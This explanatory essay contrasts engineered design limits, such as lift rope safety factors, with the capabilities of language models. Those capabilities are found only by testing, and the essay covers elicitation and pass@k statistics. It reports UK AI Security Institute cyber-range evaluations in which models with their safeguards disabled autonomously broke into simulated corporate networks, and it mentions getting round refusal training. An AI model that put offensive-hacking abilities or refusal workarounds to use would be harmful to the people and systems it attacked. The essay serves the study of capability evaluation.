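# Whether the limits of a trained AI system are fixed in advance, and why its abilities are uneven

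## Design limits in engineered systems and learned abilities in AI models

A design limit is a bound on how a system may be used, which engineers work out from the design and set before anyone builds the system. Bridges, cranes and lifts have design limits. By contrast, developers train the AI models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants on very large amounts of data, then learn what the models can do mostly by testing them. The models' abilities are often uneven, and a model can do expert work on one task but fail at another that people find easy.

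The plate in a passenger lift gives a rated load in kilograms and a maximum number of persons. In the European Union, the installer sets that load in writing before the lift carries passengers. *Annex I Essential Health and Safety Requirements* (2014), part of the EU's directive on lifts, requires the car to have the space and strength to match the rated load. It also requires that the lift not start normally when it carries more.

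By contrast, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had no equivalent of a rated load for a language model's ability to write a mathematical proof. In September 2026 it published a proof by an internal AI system that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that a smooth flow can break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. After hearing rumours that others had resolved two of these problems, the company "launched an effort to evaluate [the system] on all open Millennium Prize problems", as quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes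 Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown: "We didn't expect it to solve any." The system had its proof after about 88 hours.

The result also led to a dispute. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had worked for nearly a year on closely related problems using OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before its release but, The Pioneer reports, could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The company therefore could not fully explain what had contributed to an ability it had been unable to predict.

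### From specification to test load

A design limit starts with a specification, such as how many people and kilograms a lift must carry and how fast it must travel. Engineers then need the properties of the materials. For a lift rope, the most important is the breaking load, which rope makers measure by pulling samples apart. The engineers calculate the force that each rope will carry in service and choose ropes that could bear many times that force.

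The European lift standard EN 81-20, quoted in Elevator World's *On the Safety Factor of Suspension Ropes*, defines the safety factor as the minimum breaking load of one rope divided by the greatest force in it when the car is stopped at the lowest landing with its rated load. A lift code of practice, *Suspension and safety gear*, requires a factor of at least 12 where three or more ropes hold the car. Elsewhere the code sets a minimum of 8, where the factor is the number of ropes times the guaranteed breaking load of one, divided by the total load hanging from them.

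A lift might have a rated load of 630 kg, a car of 900 kg and 70 kg of rope. Fully loaded, its ropes hold 1,600 kg, a force of about 15.7 kilonewtons (kN). Four ropes with a guaranteed breaking load of 50 kN each could bear 200 kN, so the safety factor is 200 divided by 15.7, or about 12.7, and the design passes the stricter rule. On paper the ropes would break only with some 19 tonnes in the car, though the load marked on the plate is 630 kg. The margin covers wear, shocks, manufacturing faults and anything the calculation omits. Elevator World points out that the standard's own definition misses the worst case in some lifts, because the force in a rope peaks with the car somewhere other than the lowest landing. An engineer can find an error of that kind by reading the calculation.

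The lift is tested only after the installer has calculated how much load it can bear. The final inspection under the EU directive includes a static test at 1.25 times the rated load, which is 787.5 kg for this lift, and an independent body then checks the lift for distortion. During the test, the ropes carry less than a tenth of their breaking load. A pass shows that this particular lift matches the calculation.

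Engineers also set limits of this sort for systems with learned parts. An automated vehicle typically recognises pedestrians and lane markings using neural networks trained on many example images, and the design of a network does not show which pedestrians it will miss. Developers therefore let the vehicle drive itself only under certain conditions, called its operational design domain. ACT Research's *what is operational design domain* gives the definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016 as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system "is designed to function". The international standard *Road Vehicles* specifies how to describe these conditions, including fixed attributes, such as the type of road, and changing ones, such as the weather. The standard applies mainly to vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves in some conditions. At level 5,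 the domain is unlimited by definition.

A developer might confine a driverless taxi to one city, to roads below a certain speed and to days without snow. These are real design limits, and the developer sets them in advance. But the developer can't derive them from the properties of the network, as an engineer can derive the number of ropes needed from their breaking load. The evidence that the vehicle drives safely within these limits has to come from testing it in scenarios, either simulated or on the road.

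### How developers make a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six models, the five largest of which have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. A neural network computes each prediction from the input text through a long series of simple calculations. Numbers called weights, or parameters, determine how strongly each step affects the next. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion parameters.

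The network's weights start out random. During training, the network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next to calculate the loss, a measure of prediction error. The loss on one token is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and developers average it over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. A procedure called backpropagation works out which direction each weight should move to reduce the loss, the program shifts all the weights slightly, and the process repeats with the next stretch of text. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer on these models that nobody types in the fact that apples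 grow on trees or the rule that the verb "bring" needs an object.

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training. Olmo 3 is a set of models whose makers have published every step of their development. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training a 32-billion-weight model on 5.5 trillion tokens, which occupied up to 1,024 specialised chips for about six weeks. The amount of calculation a run uses is called compute. Including all later stages, the work took about 56 days and cost about $2.75 million. This is a small project by industry standards; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

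The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, describes a base model as having learned exactly one skill, predicting the next token. Given a question, it may well continue the text instead of answering. Many developers now add a middle stage of training with more carefully chosen data. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for this stage, with more long documents, code and worked reasoning.

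Post-training turns the predictor into something people can use. Developers show the model examples of good answers, and often pairs of its own answers marked to show which one people preferred. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training program strengthens whatever led to a reward. If a second model judges the attempts, flattery and padding can earn a high score, a weakness that *What Broke & Why* singles out. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an ordinary program instead checks the result, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct or code passes its tests. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Mellum 2 preferred RLVR because every task in their training set allowed an unambiguous automatic check.

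Developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what a model can do. They run these tests throughout development and use the scores to choose among versions.

Chance also affects how a model turns out. A number called the random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, and two runs that differ only in the seed produce different models. The difference in loss is small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models of 300 million weights in groups of five and found a standard deviation of about 0.008. The evidence on benchmark scores is mixed. Three runs at 3 billion weights in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) had similar average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, but *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy at 1.3 billion weights varied greatly from seed to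 seed, even with the order of the data held constant. Averaging may explain part of the disagreement, because it can hide swings on single tasks. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty runs at five model sizes and found that most followed much the same course, with a few outliers. All these models are small, and it is hard to know how much the seed matters in the largest ones, because few developers can afford to train such a model twice.

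### What the developers choose

Developers make decisions at every step of building a model. The K2 Team chose the number of layers in the network, the size of the vocabulary, the mix of web text, code and mathematics, the speed at which the weights change, and the subjects for reinforcement learning. A few such choices are design limits in the full sense. One is the context window, the longest stretch of text that a model can take in at once. The K2 Team extended it in stages to 512,000 tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues stopped at 65,000. Anyone can know that figure before training begins, but developers have to test the model to find out whether it makes good use of a document of that length.

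None of the steps contains a list of the tasks that the finished model will be able to do. The closest thing to one is the choice of targets in post-training, and *K2-Horizon* shows that a model can still fall short in a targeted area. For the largest model, the team used reinforcement learning to train five separate versions, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. They merged the five and tested the result for remaining gaps, such as trouble with unfamiliar formats in the software that connects a model to its tools. They then ran another round of training on those gaps. The final model ranked first or second on most agentic and coding benchmarks against four comparable open models. Its main gap was expert-level science, although scientific reasoning had been one of the five targets.

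The smaller models also had unexpected problems. Long training on extended tasks made some of them prone to repeating themselves in loops, so the team added a short corrective stage. With the smallest, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone led to entropy collapse, a loss of variety in a model's outputs, so the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding.

Developers have some idea of what training will produce, and they often achieve what they aim for. The Olmo team (Ettinger and colleagues) wanted better reasoning, and its model scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition, up from 0.9% for the previous generation. The model's score on PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions, fell from 37.2% to 30.9%, which was presumably unintended. The team could aim to improve mathematics, but its training plan included no calculation of how high the score would be. The K2 Team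 went somewhat further and chose its data mix using benchmark scores predicted from small experiments. Such a prediction is closer to an engineer's calculation, but it extrapolates from earlier test results, whereas an engineer works from the properties of the parts.

Trott makes a similar distinction in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* Engineers set the training data, starting weights, objective and architecture, but they typically don't control the mechanisms that form inside the model. He compares this to training a machine of cogs and levers to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes, then finding that it has learned to drive. Trott has reservations about the popular saying that such models are "grown, not made", because it doesn't specify what people fail to understand. Developers know what they train a model to do and how the training works, but they know much less about why it ends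 up able to do things nobody explicitly trained it to do.

### Aircraft, drugs and ordinary software

Plenty of engineering also involves trying things out, but aircraft engineers predict limits before testing them. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can safely fly. Before test pilots explore that envelope in the air, engineers calculate the speed at which flutter, a vibration that feeds on the airflow and can destroy a wing, should begin. The crew then works up to higher speeds in steps, comparing measurements with predictions before each increase. Engineers also design the structure to specified loads. A large airliner's wings must normally withstand at least 2.5 times the load of level flight, with an additional safety factor of 1.5. When flight test results differ from the predictions, engineers revisit their calculations and sometimes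 shrink the envelope.

Drug makers also discover their products' effects by trying them, so it would be a mistake to draw a sharp division between AI and all other technology. A chemist can know every atom in a molecule, much as a developer can read every weight in a model, and still need trials to learn what it will do in a patient. Pfizer tested sildenafil as a treatment for angina, a heart condition, learned from the volunteers that it caused erections, and later sold it as Viagra. Rare side effects often appear only after approval, when many more people take the drug. One difference is that a trial usually tests a drug for a specific condition at a specific dose, whereas people bring tasks of every kind to a general-purpose model, including tasks that no tester thought of.

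Ordinary software also does things that its programmers never planned. CSET observes that in computer science, emergence (behaviour of the whole that is hard to foresee from the parts) usually means bugs. A bug is behaviour the programmer didn't intend, and with enough patience the programmer can trace it to particular lines of code and change them. In a trained model, the wanted behaviour is emergent too, or "discovered, not designed", as CSET puts it. No line of code contains the ability to do three-digit addition. Researchers looking for the mechanism behind such an ability start from the trained weights, and Trott notes that they generally can't be certain they have identified it correctly.

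Tests serve different purposes for the lift and the language model. If the inspector lost the record of the 787.5 kg test, the owner would have to repeat it, but the calculation of what the ropes can bear would still be valid. A developer who lost every test result for a language model would have little beyond the training recipe, the context window and some forecasts from which to judge its limits. In this respect, the aircraft is more like the lift, and the drug is more like the model.

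With a model, people may even have to write the test after they see the result. OpenAI submitted an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a theory of fundamental forces, exists mathematically, and offered a formal theorem as the test. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that theorem a little too weak to establish that the theory was the right one. They had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed.

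## What counts as a capability, and how its boundary is found after training

For testing purposes, a capability is a task or kind of task that a system can do at a stated success rate under stated conditions. The capability boundary separates the tasks the system does at that rate from the tasks it doesn't. If people leave out the rate or the conditions, they can agree about every test result and still disagree about what a model can do. For example, people now say that OpenAI's internal system can prove hard theorems after it produced one proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, but when they say that a chatbot can do long division, they mean that it gets nearly every problem right.

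### Four definitions

Three awkward cases help in comparing definitions of a capability. A model may guess the right answer by luck. It may misread a question and answer a different one well. It may fail with an ordinary prompt (the text a user gives it) but succeed with a better one.

On the loosest definition, a model has a capability if it succeeds at the task once. A model that picks at random among four options would then count as capable of answering almost any multiple-choice question, because its chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7%. A single success is much better evidence when the task can't be done by guessing, as with a long mathematical proof. Under this definition, a model also counts as capable if it succeeds once but fails at other times because it misread the question or was given a poor prompt, which is sensible.

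Many researchers set a success rate instead. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that a model has a capability if its average score is high enough:

E[m(f; q, p)] ≥ τ

Here m is the score of the model f on question q with prompt p, E is the average over many questions and prompts, and τ is a baseline. The average must stay well above the baseline even when the wording changes slightly. If the baseline is the score from guessing, lucky guesses no longer count. But a misread question now lowers the score just as a wrong calculation does, and the average can hide a skill that needs a particular prompt. If one prompt in ten gives 90% accuracy and the other nine give 10%, the average is 18%.

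Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, set thresholds for single problems. They call a problem feasible for a model if each attempt has at least a 12.5% chance of success, or one correct answer in eight attempts on average. They treat a problem as out of the model's reach if the chance is below about 2.3%, and as transitional if it is in between. They chose 12.5% partly to exclude lucky guesses. That works for their own test, in which models calculate in unfamiliar algebras and must write out the exact result. But random guessing would meet the threshold on any four-option question, so the right threshold depends on how easy the task is to guess.

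Safety testers often want to know the most that a skilled user could get a model to do. They define a capability as what the model does under the best available elicitation, which is the combination of prompts, tools, number of attempts and fine-tuning (a modest amount of further training) that gets the best performance. They report the highest score across prompts rather than the average, so a badly worded prompt doesn't lower the result, and a clearer one corrects most misreadings.

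Trying many prompts, though, makes a high score by luck more likely. If a tester tries 100 useless prompts on the same 20 four-option questions and the model guesses every time, there is about a 75% chance that at least one prompt scores 10 or more, when guessing should give 5 on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the score on another. It is harder to decide where elicitation ends. With enough fine-tuning a model may learn a task it could never do before, so testers have to say how much training still counts as bringing out an ability the model already had.

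Under a fourth definition, which philosophers developed for people, someone can swim if she would swim were she to try. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapted this "conditional analysis" to models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model has a capability if "trying" to do the task would reliably lead to success. Requiring reliability rules out lucky guesses. A model that misreads a question has attempted a different task, so its failure doesn't show that it lacks the capability. The same may be true of a model that answers immediately when a better prompt would have made it work through the problem.

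The weak point of the conditional analysis is the word "tried". Critics of the analysis as applied to people point to someone in a coma, who might well walk if she tried but can't try. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that post-training has taught to refuse certain requests, though it would handle them well if it tried. The analysis counts this model as capable, and safety testers would probably agree, because somebody may find a way round the refusals. But a language model has no obvious inner act of trying, and testers can only look for signs of one in its output. If they can blame any failure on a lack of trying, no failure will count as evidence that the model lacks a capability.

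### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, which is what she actually says, slips included. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, make a similar distinction for language models. They treat a benchmark score as a noisy observation of a capability that nobody sees directly. In slightly simplified notation, the score is

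s = T(D, π, δ, ρ, f) + ε

where T is the testing procedure, D the set of questions, π the way of prompting, δ the method for choosing each token, ρ the rule for reading and marking answers, f the model, and ε the noise from things like ambiguous questions. A tester who changes π, δ or ρ can move the score without touching the model.

In one of their cases, a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from about 47 to 25 after further pre-training. The drop was a failure of performance, although it looked as if the new data had damaged the model's reasoning. The team read the answers and found that the model often gave the correct one and then kept writing. The training run had left out the loss on the token that ends a text, so the model had stopped learning when to finish. When the team restored that loss and used the same data, the score rose to 66.

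In the team's other case, by contrast, a model initially solved no problems from the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers identified combinations of operations it struggled with, such as counting while tracking several constraints. After training on examples with those combinations, the model solved 26.67% of the problems within 128 attempts.

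Balasubramanian and colleagues call an ability latent if prompting, or directly changing the model's internal calculations while it runs, can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. By these definitions, the AIME skills look absent before the extra training. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts could also fail 128 times in a row.

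*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of the work so far. A model may perform well in one harness and poorly in another, as the K2 Team found when its model had trouble with unfamiliar formats. An agent test therefore measures the model and harness together, and running the same weights in different software may give different results.

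### At least one success, or all of them

A language model usually chooses its tokens partly at random, so it can succeed and fail at the same task on different runs. Testers summarise this in two main ways. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

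pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Testers don't know p, so they run the task n times, count c successes and estimate the two figures from those:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a.

If a model answers correctly in 5 of 6 runs, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 0.83. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs. Pass@4 requires at least one success among the four, and since only one run failed, every choice meets that requirement, so pass@4 is 1. Pass^4 requires all four to succeed, and only 5 of the 15 choices leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. A tester who requires a 90% success rate would place the task inside the model's boundary on pass@4 and well outside it on pass^4.

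Six runs also leave a lot of doubt about p. Putting 5/6 into the formula for pass^4 gives 0.48, compared with the count-based estimate of 0.33. The count-based estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, whereas the plug-in figure tends to be too high. Neither is precise, because with 5 successes in 6 runs the 95% confidence interval for p extends from 36% to over 99%, which would allow a pass^4 between 2% and 98%.

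Testers average these figures over all the problems in a benchmark, which can hide large differences. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 0.5, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. With four attempts, the first model stays at 0.5 on both measures, while the second has a pass@4 of 0.94 and a pass^4 of 0.06. Earlier researchers had found that RLVR, the kind of post-training that rewards answers a program can check, raised pass@k when k was small but lowered it when k was large. Wang and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain why: the pattern would appear if training made the model almost certain to solve some problems and almost certain to fail others.

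The right measure depends on how the model will be used. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can generate a hundred attempts and discard the bad ones, so pass@100 is a fair measure of how useful the model is to her. Someone who lets an agent pay invoices unattended needs something close to pass^k, where k is the number of invoices.

### Why a failure gives only a lower bound

Success on a task that can't be done by luck shows that the system can do it under the conditions of the test. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the system may lack the ability, or it may have had an unlucky run, a poor prompt or too little time. Testers therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what the system can do.

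A model that fails a task ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, using the usual 95% bound. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it fails all ten by chance with probability (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% until p reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. For larger numbers of attempts, the rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n after n straight failures.

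Wang and colleagues get their 2.3% threshold from this rule, with n = 128. They describe a problem below the threshold as effectively a zero-probability event for the model. That seems too strong, because the rule only sets an upper bound on the success rate. A model with a 2% success rate would solve the problem about 20 times in 1,000 attempts, and an attacker or a mathematician with a big budget may well make that many.

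Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct for a bad prompt or a broken test harness. If the prompt misleads the model every time, a tester who records 10,000 failures learns only that the model fails with that prompt. The bound therefore applies only to the conditions of the test, and no number of failures proves that a model would fail under all conditions.

Successes can also mislead, because the model may have seen the answer in its training data or the marking program may have accepted a wrong answer. Testers can usually check for these faults by examining the successful run. When a model fails, however, they can't check whether a prompt nobody thought of would have worked.

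### How elicitation moves the boundary

The best-known example comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022), which tested a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on arithmetic word problems. The model got 17.7% of one set right with a plain prompt. When the prompt included "Let's think step by step", the model wrote out its working and got 78.7% right. Its weights were the same in both tests, so anyone who had used only the plain prompt would have wrongly put these problems outside its boundary. Developers later trained their models to work step by step without being asked, so adding the phrase now makes less difference.

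Balasubramanian and colleagues recently measured the same effect without changing the prompt. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the activations of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model with and without a step-by-step prompt. They averaged the differences to get a direction, converted it to fit a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, and added it to that model's activations as it worked. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 8.0% to 20.1%. The post-trained version of the same model scored 18.2% with a step-by-step prompt.

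They repeated the exercise with a direction for mathematical reasoning, taken from a 4-billion-weight model, and raised a 14-billion-weight base model's score on a set of exam questions from 61.1% to 71.3%. The post-trained version scored 67.8%. This suggests that a base model can have more mathematical skill than its ordinary scores show, and that even post-training may not bring all of it out.

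The researchers seem to have amplified an ability the target model already had, although it is hard to rule out altogether that they imported it from the donor model. A single direction per layer can carry little information about how to solve a competition problem, and in the second experiment the donor was the smaller model. The gains were also larger where pre-training had already given the target model more of the skill.

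Fine-tuning can move the boundary much further, but researchers disagree about what it does. Some hold that RLVR only brings out abilities that pre-training has already created, because a model that never produces a correct solution gets no reward and has nothing to learn from. Others believe that RLVR creates new abilities. Wang and colleagues, who side with the second group, trained models only on single operations in four invented or unfamiliar algebras, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The models' success rates on the chains correlated with the product of their success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

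A modest improvement on each step of a task can look like a new ability because the steps' success rates multiply. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes a five-step chain with probability 0.3^5, about 0.24%. If the rate for each step rises to 70%, the chain succeeds 17% of the time. Under Wang and colleagues' thresholds, the chain has gone from out of reach to feasible. But before the improvement, the model would have had a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and a 99% chance in 2,000. If one success is enough to count as an ability, the model had it all along. Much of the argument over whether RLVR creates abilities depends on which definition is used, although that choice doesn't settle cases where the success rate on some step is zero.

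A model's measured abilities also depend on its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write while working. Some testers now state the budget as part of the result. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK's AI Security Institute measures the longest cybersecurity task a model can complete with 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A task's length is the time human experts need to complete it. The same model would get a different figure at a different reliability or token limit.

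### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government, ran tests during 2026 that give an unusually clear record of a measured boundary moving. It uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from a starting point inside. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps.

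| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, tested again | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
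| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview finished three times and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, but this is weaker evidence of a difference in ability than it looks. If the two models had the same true success rate and three of their 20 combined runs succeeded, all three would belong to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16, which is more informative.

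The institute tested older models less extensively. It ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with no more than 10 million tokens, and gave several others only five runs at the full 100 million. The models kept making progress as their token budgets grew, and the institute expected Mythos Preview to improve further beyond 100 million tokens. The boundary it found therefore depended partly on the budget it used.

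Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported soon afterwards that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same range in 2 of 10 runs. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged around 22 steps at 100 million tokens. Neither completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of that range, which blocked the test of its ability to attack industrial equipment. The institute pointed out that the failure was therefore weak evidence about that ability.

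The AI Security Institute reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10, twice the earlier rate. Even that doubling could be chance with only ten runs each, since two versions with the same true rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5's change from 2 in 10 to 3 in 10 is almost no evidence of improvement. Completing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because one success is enough to show that a model can complete the range.

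Both ranges were easier targets because they had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In April, the institute said such tests would soon be too easy to separate the best models. It then spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but the builders of Zero Energy planted none and followed many of the usual practices for defending a network. The institute aimed to test whether a model could find a way through such a network on its own, according to its abstract for *AI Security Institute's Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra (2026)*.

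OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Twelve successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range above about 78%, by the same 95% calculation that gives an upper limit of 26% after ten failures. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The median time and cost per success fell from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

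The test conditions limit what these results show. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public can get from them. Disabling safeguards is still a sensible way to find out what a model can do, as opposed to what its developer lets it do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A success usually proves that a model has a capability, but the error weakens that inference. The runs prove that the models can break into this network with the head start, and repeating them without it would show how much it helped.

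### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The institute's expert-level hacking exercises are approaching saturation. No model could complete one before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Even a perfect score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because it doesn't show how far beyond the test the boundary lies.

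noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an example from ExploitBench, a test of whether models can make use of software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, because the original no longer separated models, and the score fell to 39.0%. The newer flaws may simply be harder. It is also possible that the model had met some of the older ones in training, in which case the 100% partly measured memory. The two scores alone can't settle which explanation is right, but they do show how little a perfect score says about fresh material.

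Testers usually respond by building something harder, as the institute did. That is slow, and Zero Energy took longer to build than the models took to beat it. An easier option is to get more out of the old tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation (2026)* found that transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, still held information about capability after the scores had stopped being useful. Having a judge look at transcripts in pairs worked best of the methods compared. Useful evidence appeared in the beginning, middle and end of the transcripts. In some subjects, the model's reasoning and tool use contained this evidence, while its messages added nothing. Developers of closed models may not release full transcripts, which makes this approach harder to use.

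### Searching for abilities nobody has thought to test

A benchmark can only measure what its makers thought to include. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) tried to overcome this limit by having one model invent tests for another. The first model, which they call the scientist, is given a sample of the tasks found so far and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a program with instructions and a way of marking answers. It discards ideas too similar to existing ones. The subject model then attempts the remaining tasks several times, and the system records consistent success as a discovered capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

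In the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, both invented tasks and attempted them. In 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 new tasks for about ten cents each, in 25 groups that included puzzles, code and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to do three arithmetic operations in a row. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it did the first two but not the third.

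Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic marking agreed well with theirs, with an F1 score (which combines missed and false positives and has a maximum of 1) of 0.86. The automatic marking was slightly too lenient, and agreement was worse on very difficult tasks, where a strong model's boundary is likely to lie. In one of the published successes, GPT-4o had to describe a solid from its front, side and top views. On a plain reading, the object is 7 units tall in the front view but 5 in the side view, so it is hard to say what a correct answer would have been.

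After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new, so the search was far from exhausting what GPT-4o could and couldn't do. Repeated searches with different random seeds produced similar tasks, which suggests that the method is stable. It may equally mean that the scientist keeps proposing the same kinds of task, in which case the searches would all miss the same things.

A search for capabilities can come with a guarantee when the system is simpler than a language model. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents (2021)* describes a method for planning programs, which choose sequences of actions to reach a goal. It proves that the method will find every capability with probability 1 if a fixed vocabulary of facts can express the capabilities and the number of recorded runs goes to infinity. Neither condition holds for language models,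 because people can ask a model for anything they can put into words, and testers can do only a limited number of runs.

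## In what sense a model's limits are determined in advance

Testers discover a model's limits after training, but those limits may have been fixed before testing began. The claim that a model's limits are determined in advance can mean four different things.

A limit is intended if somebody chose it and set up the system to have it. It is caused in advance if the ingredients of training (the data, architecture, objective and random seed) fix the weights, and the weights fix the limit. It is derivable if someone could prove it from a description of the system, without building it. It is forecastable if people can estimate it, with some error, from smaller or earlier models. A lift's rated load is intended and derivable, and an engineer could probably also estimate it from similar lifts. A trained model's limit can have any one of these four properties without the others.

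A driverless taxi might stay within one city because the operator's permit ends at the city boundary. Somebody chose that limit, and it did not result from training. The network might drive just as well in the next town, so neither a proof about the network nor a trend across earlier networks would show where the taxi is allowed to drive.

ChatGPT once had a limit that was determined in advance only in the sense that it had a cause. *AI governance challenges part 1*, by the European think tank CFG, recounts that when users asked ChatGPT to repeat the term "TheNitromeFan", it replied with the number 128. Something in its training produced this failure, but nobody had intended it, proved it or predicted it.

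A cap on answer length can create a limit that is only derivable. Suppose a developer caps a model's answers at 100 tokens to save money. The model then can't list 200 names in one answer, because every name takes at least one token. That is true for any weights, so training didn't cause the limit, and the developer was thinking about cost rather than lists. A forecast based on earlier models would also be wrong if successive models had managed 20, 40 and 80 names, because the trend would suggest 160 for this one.

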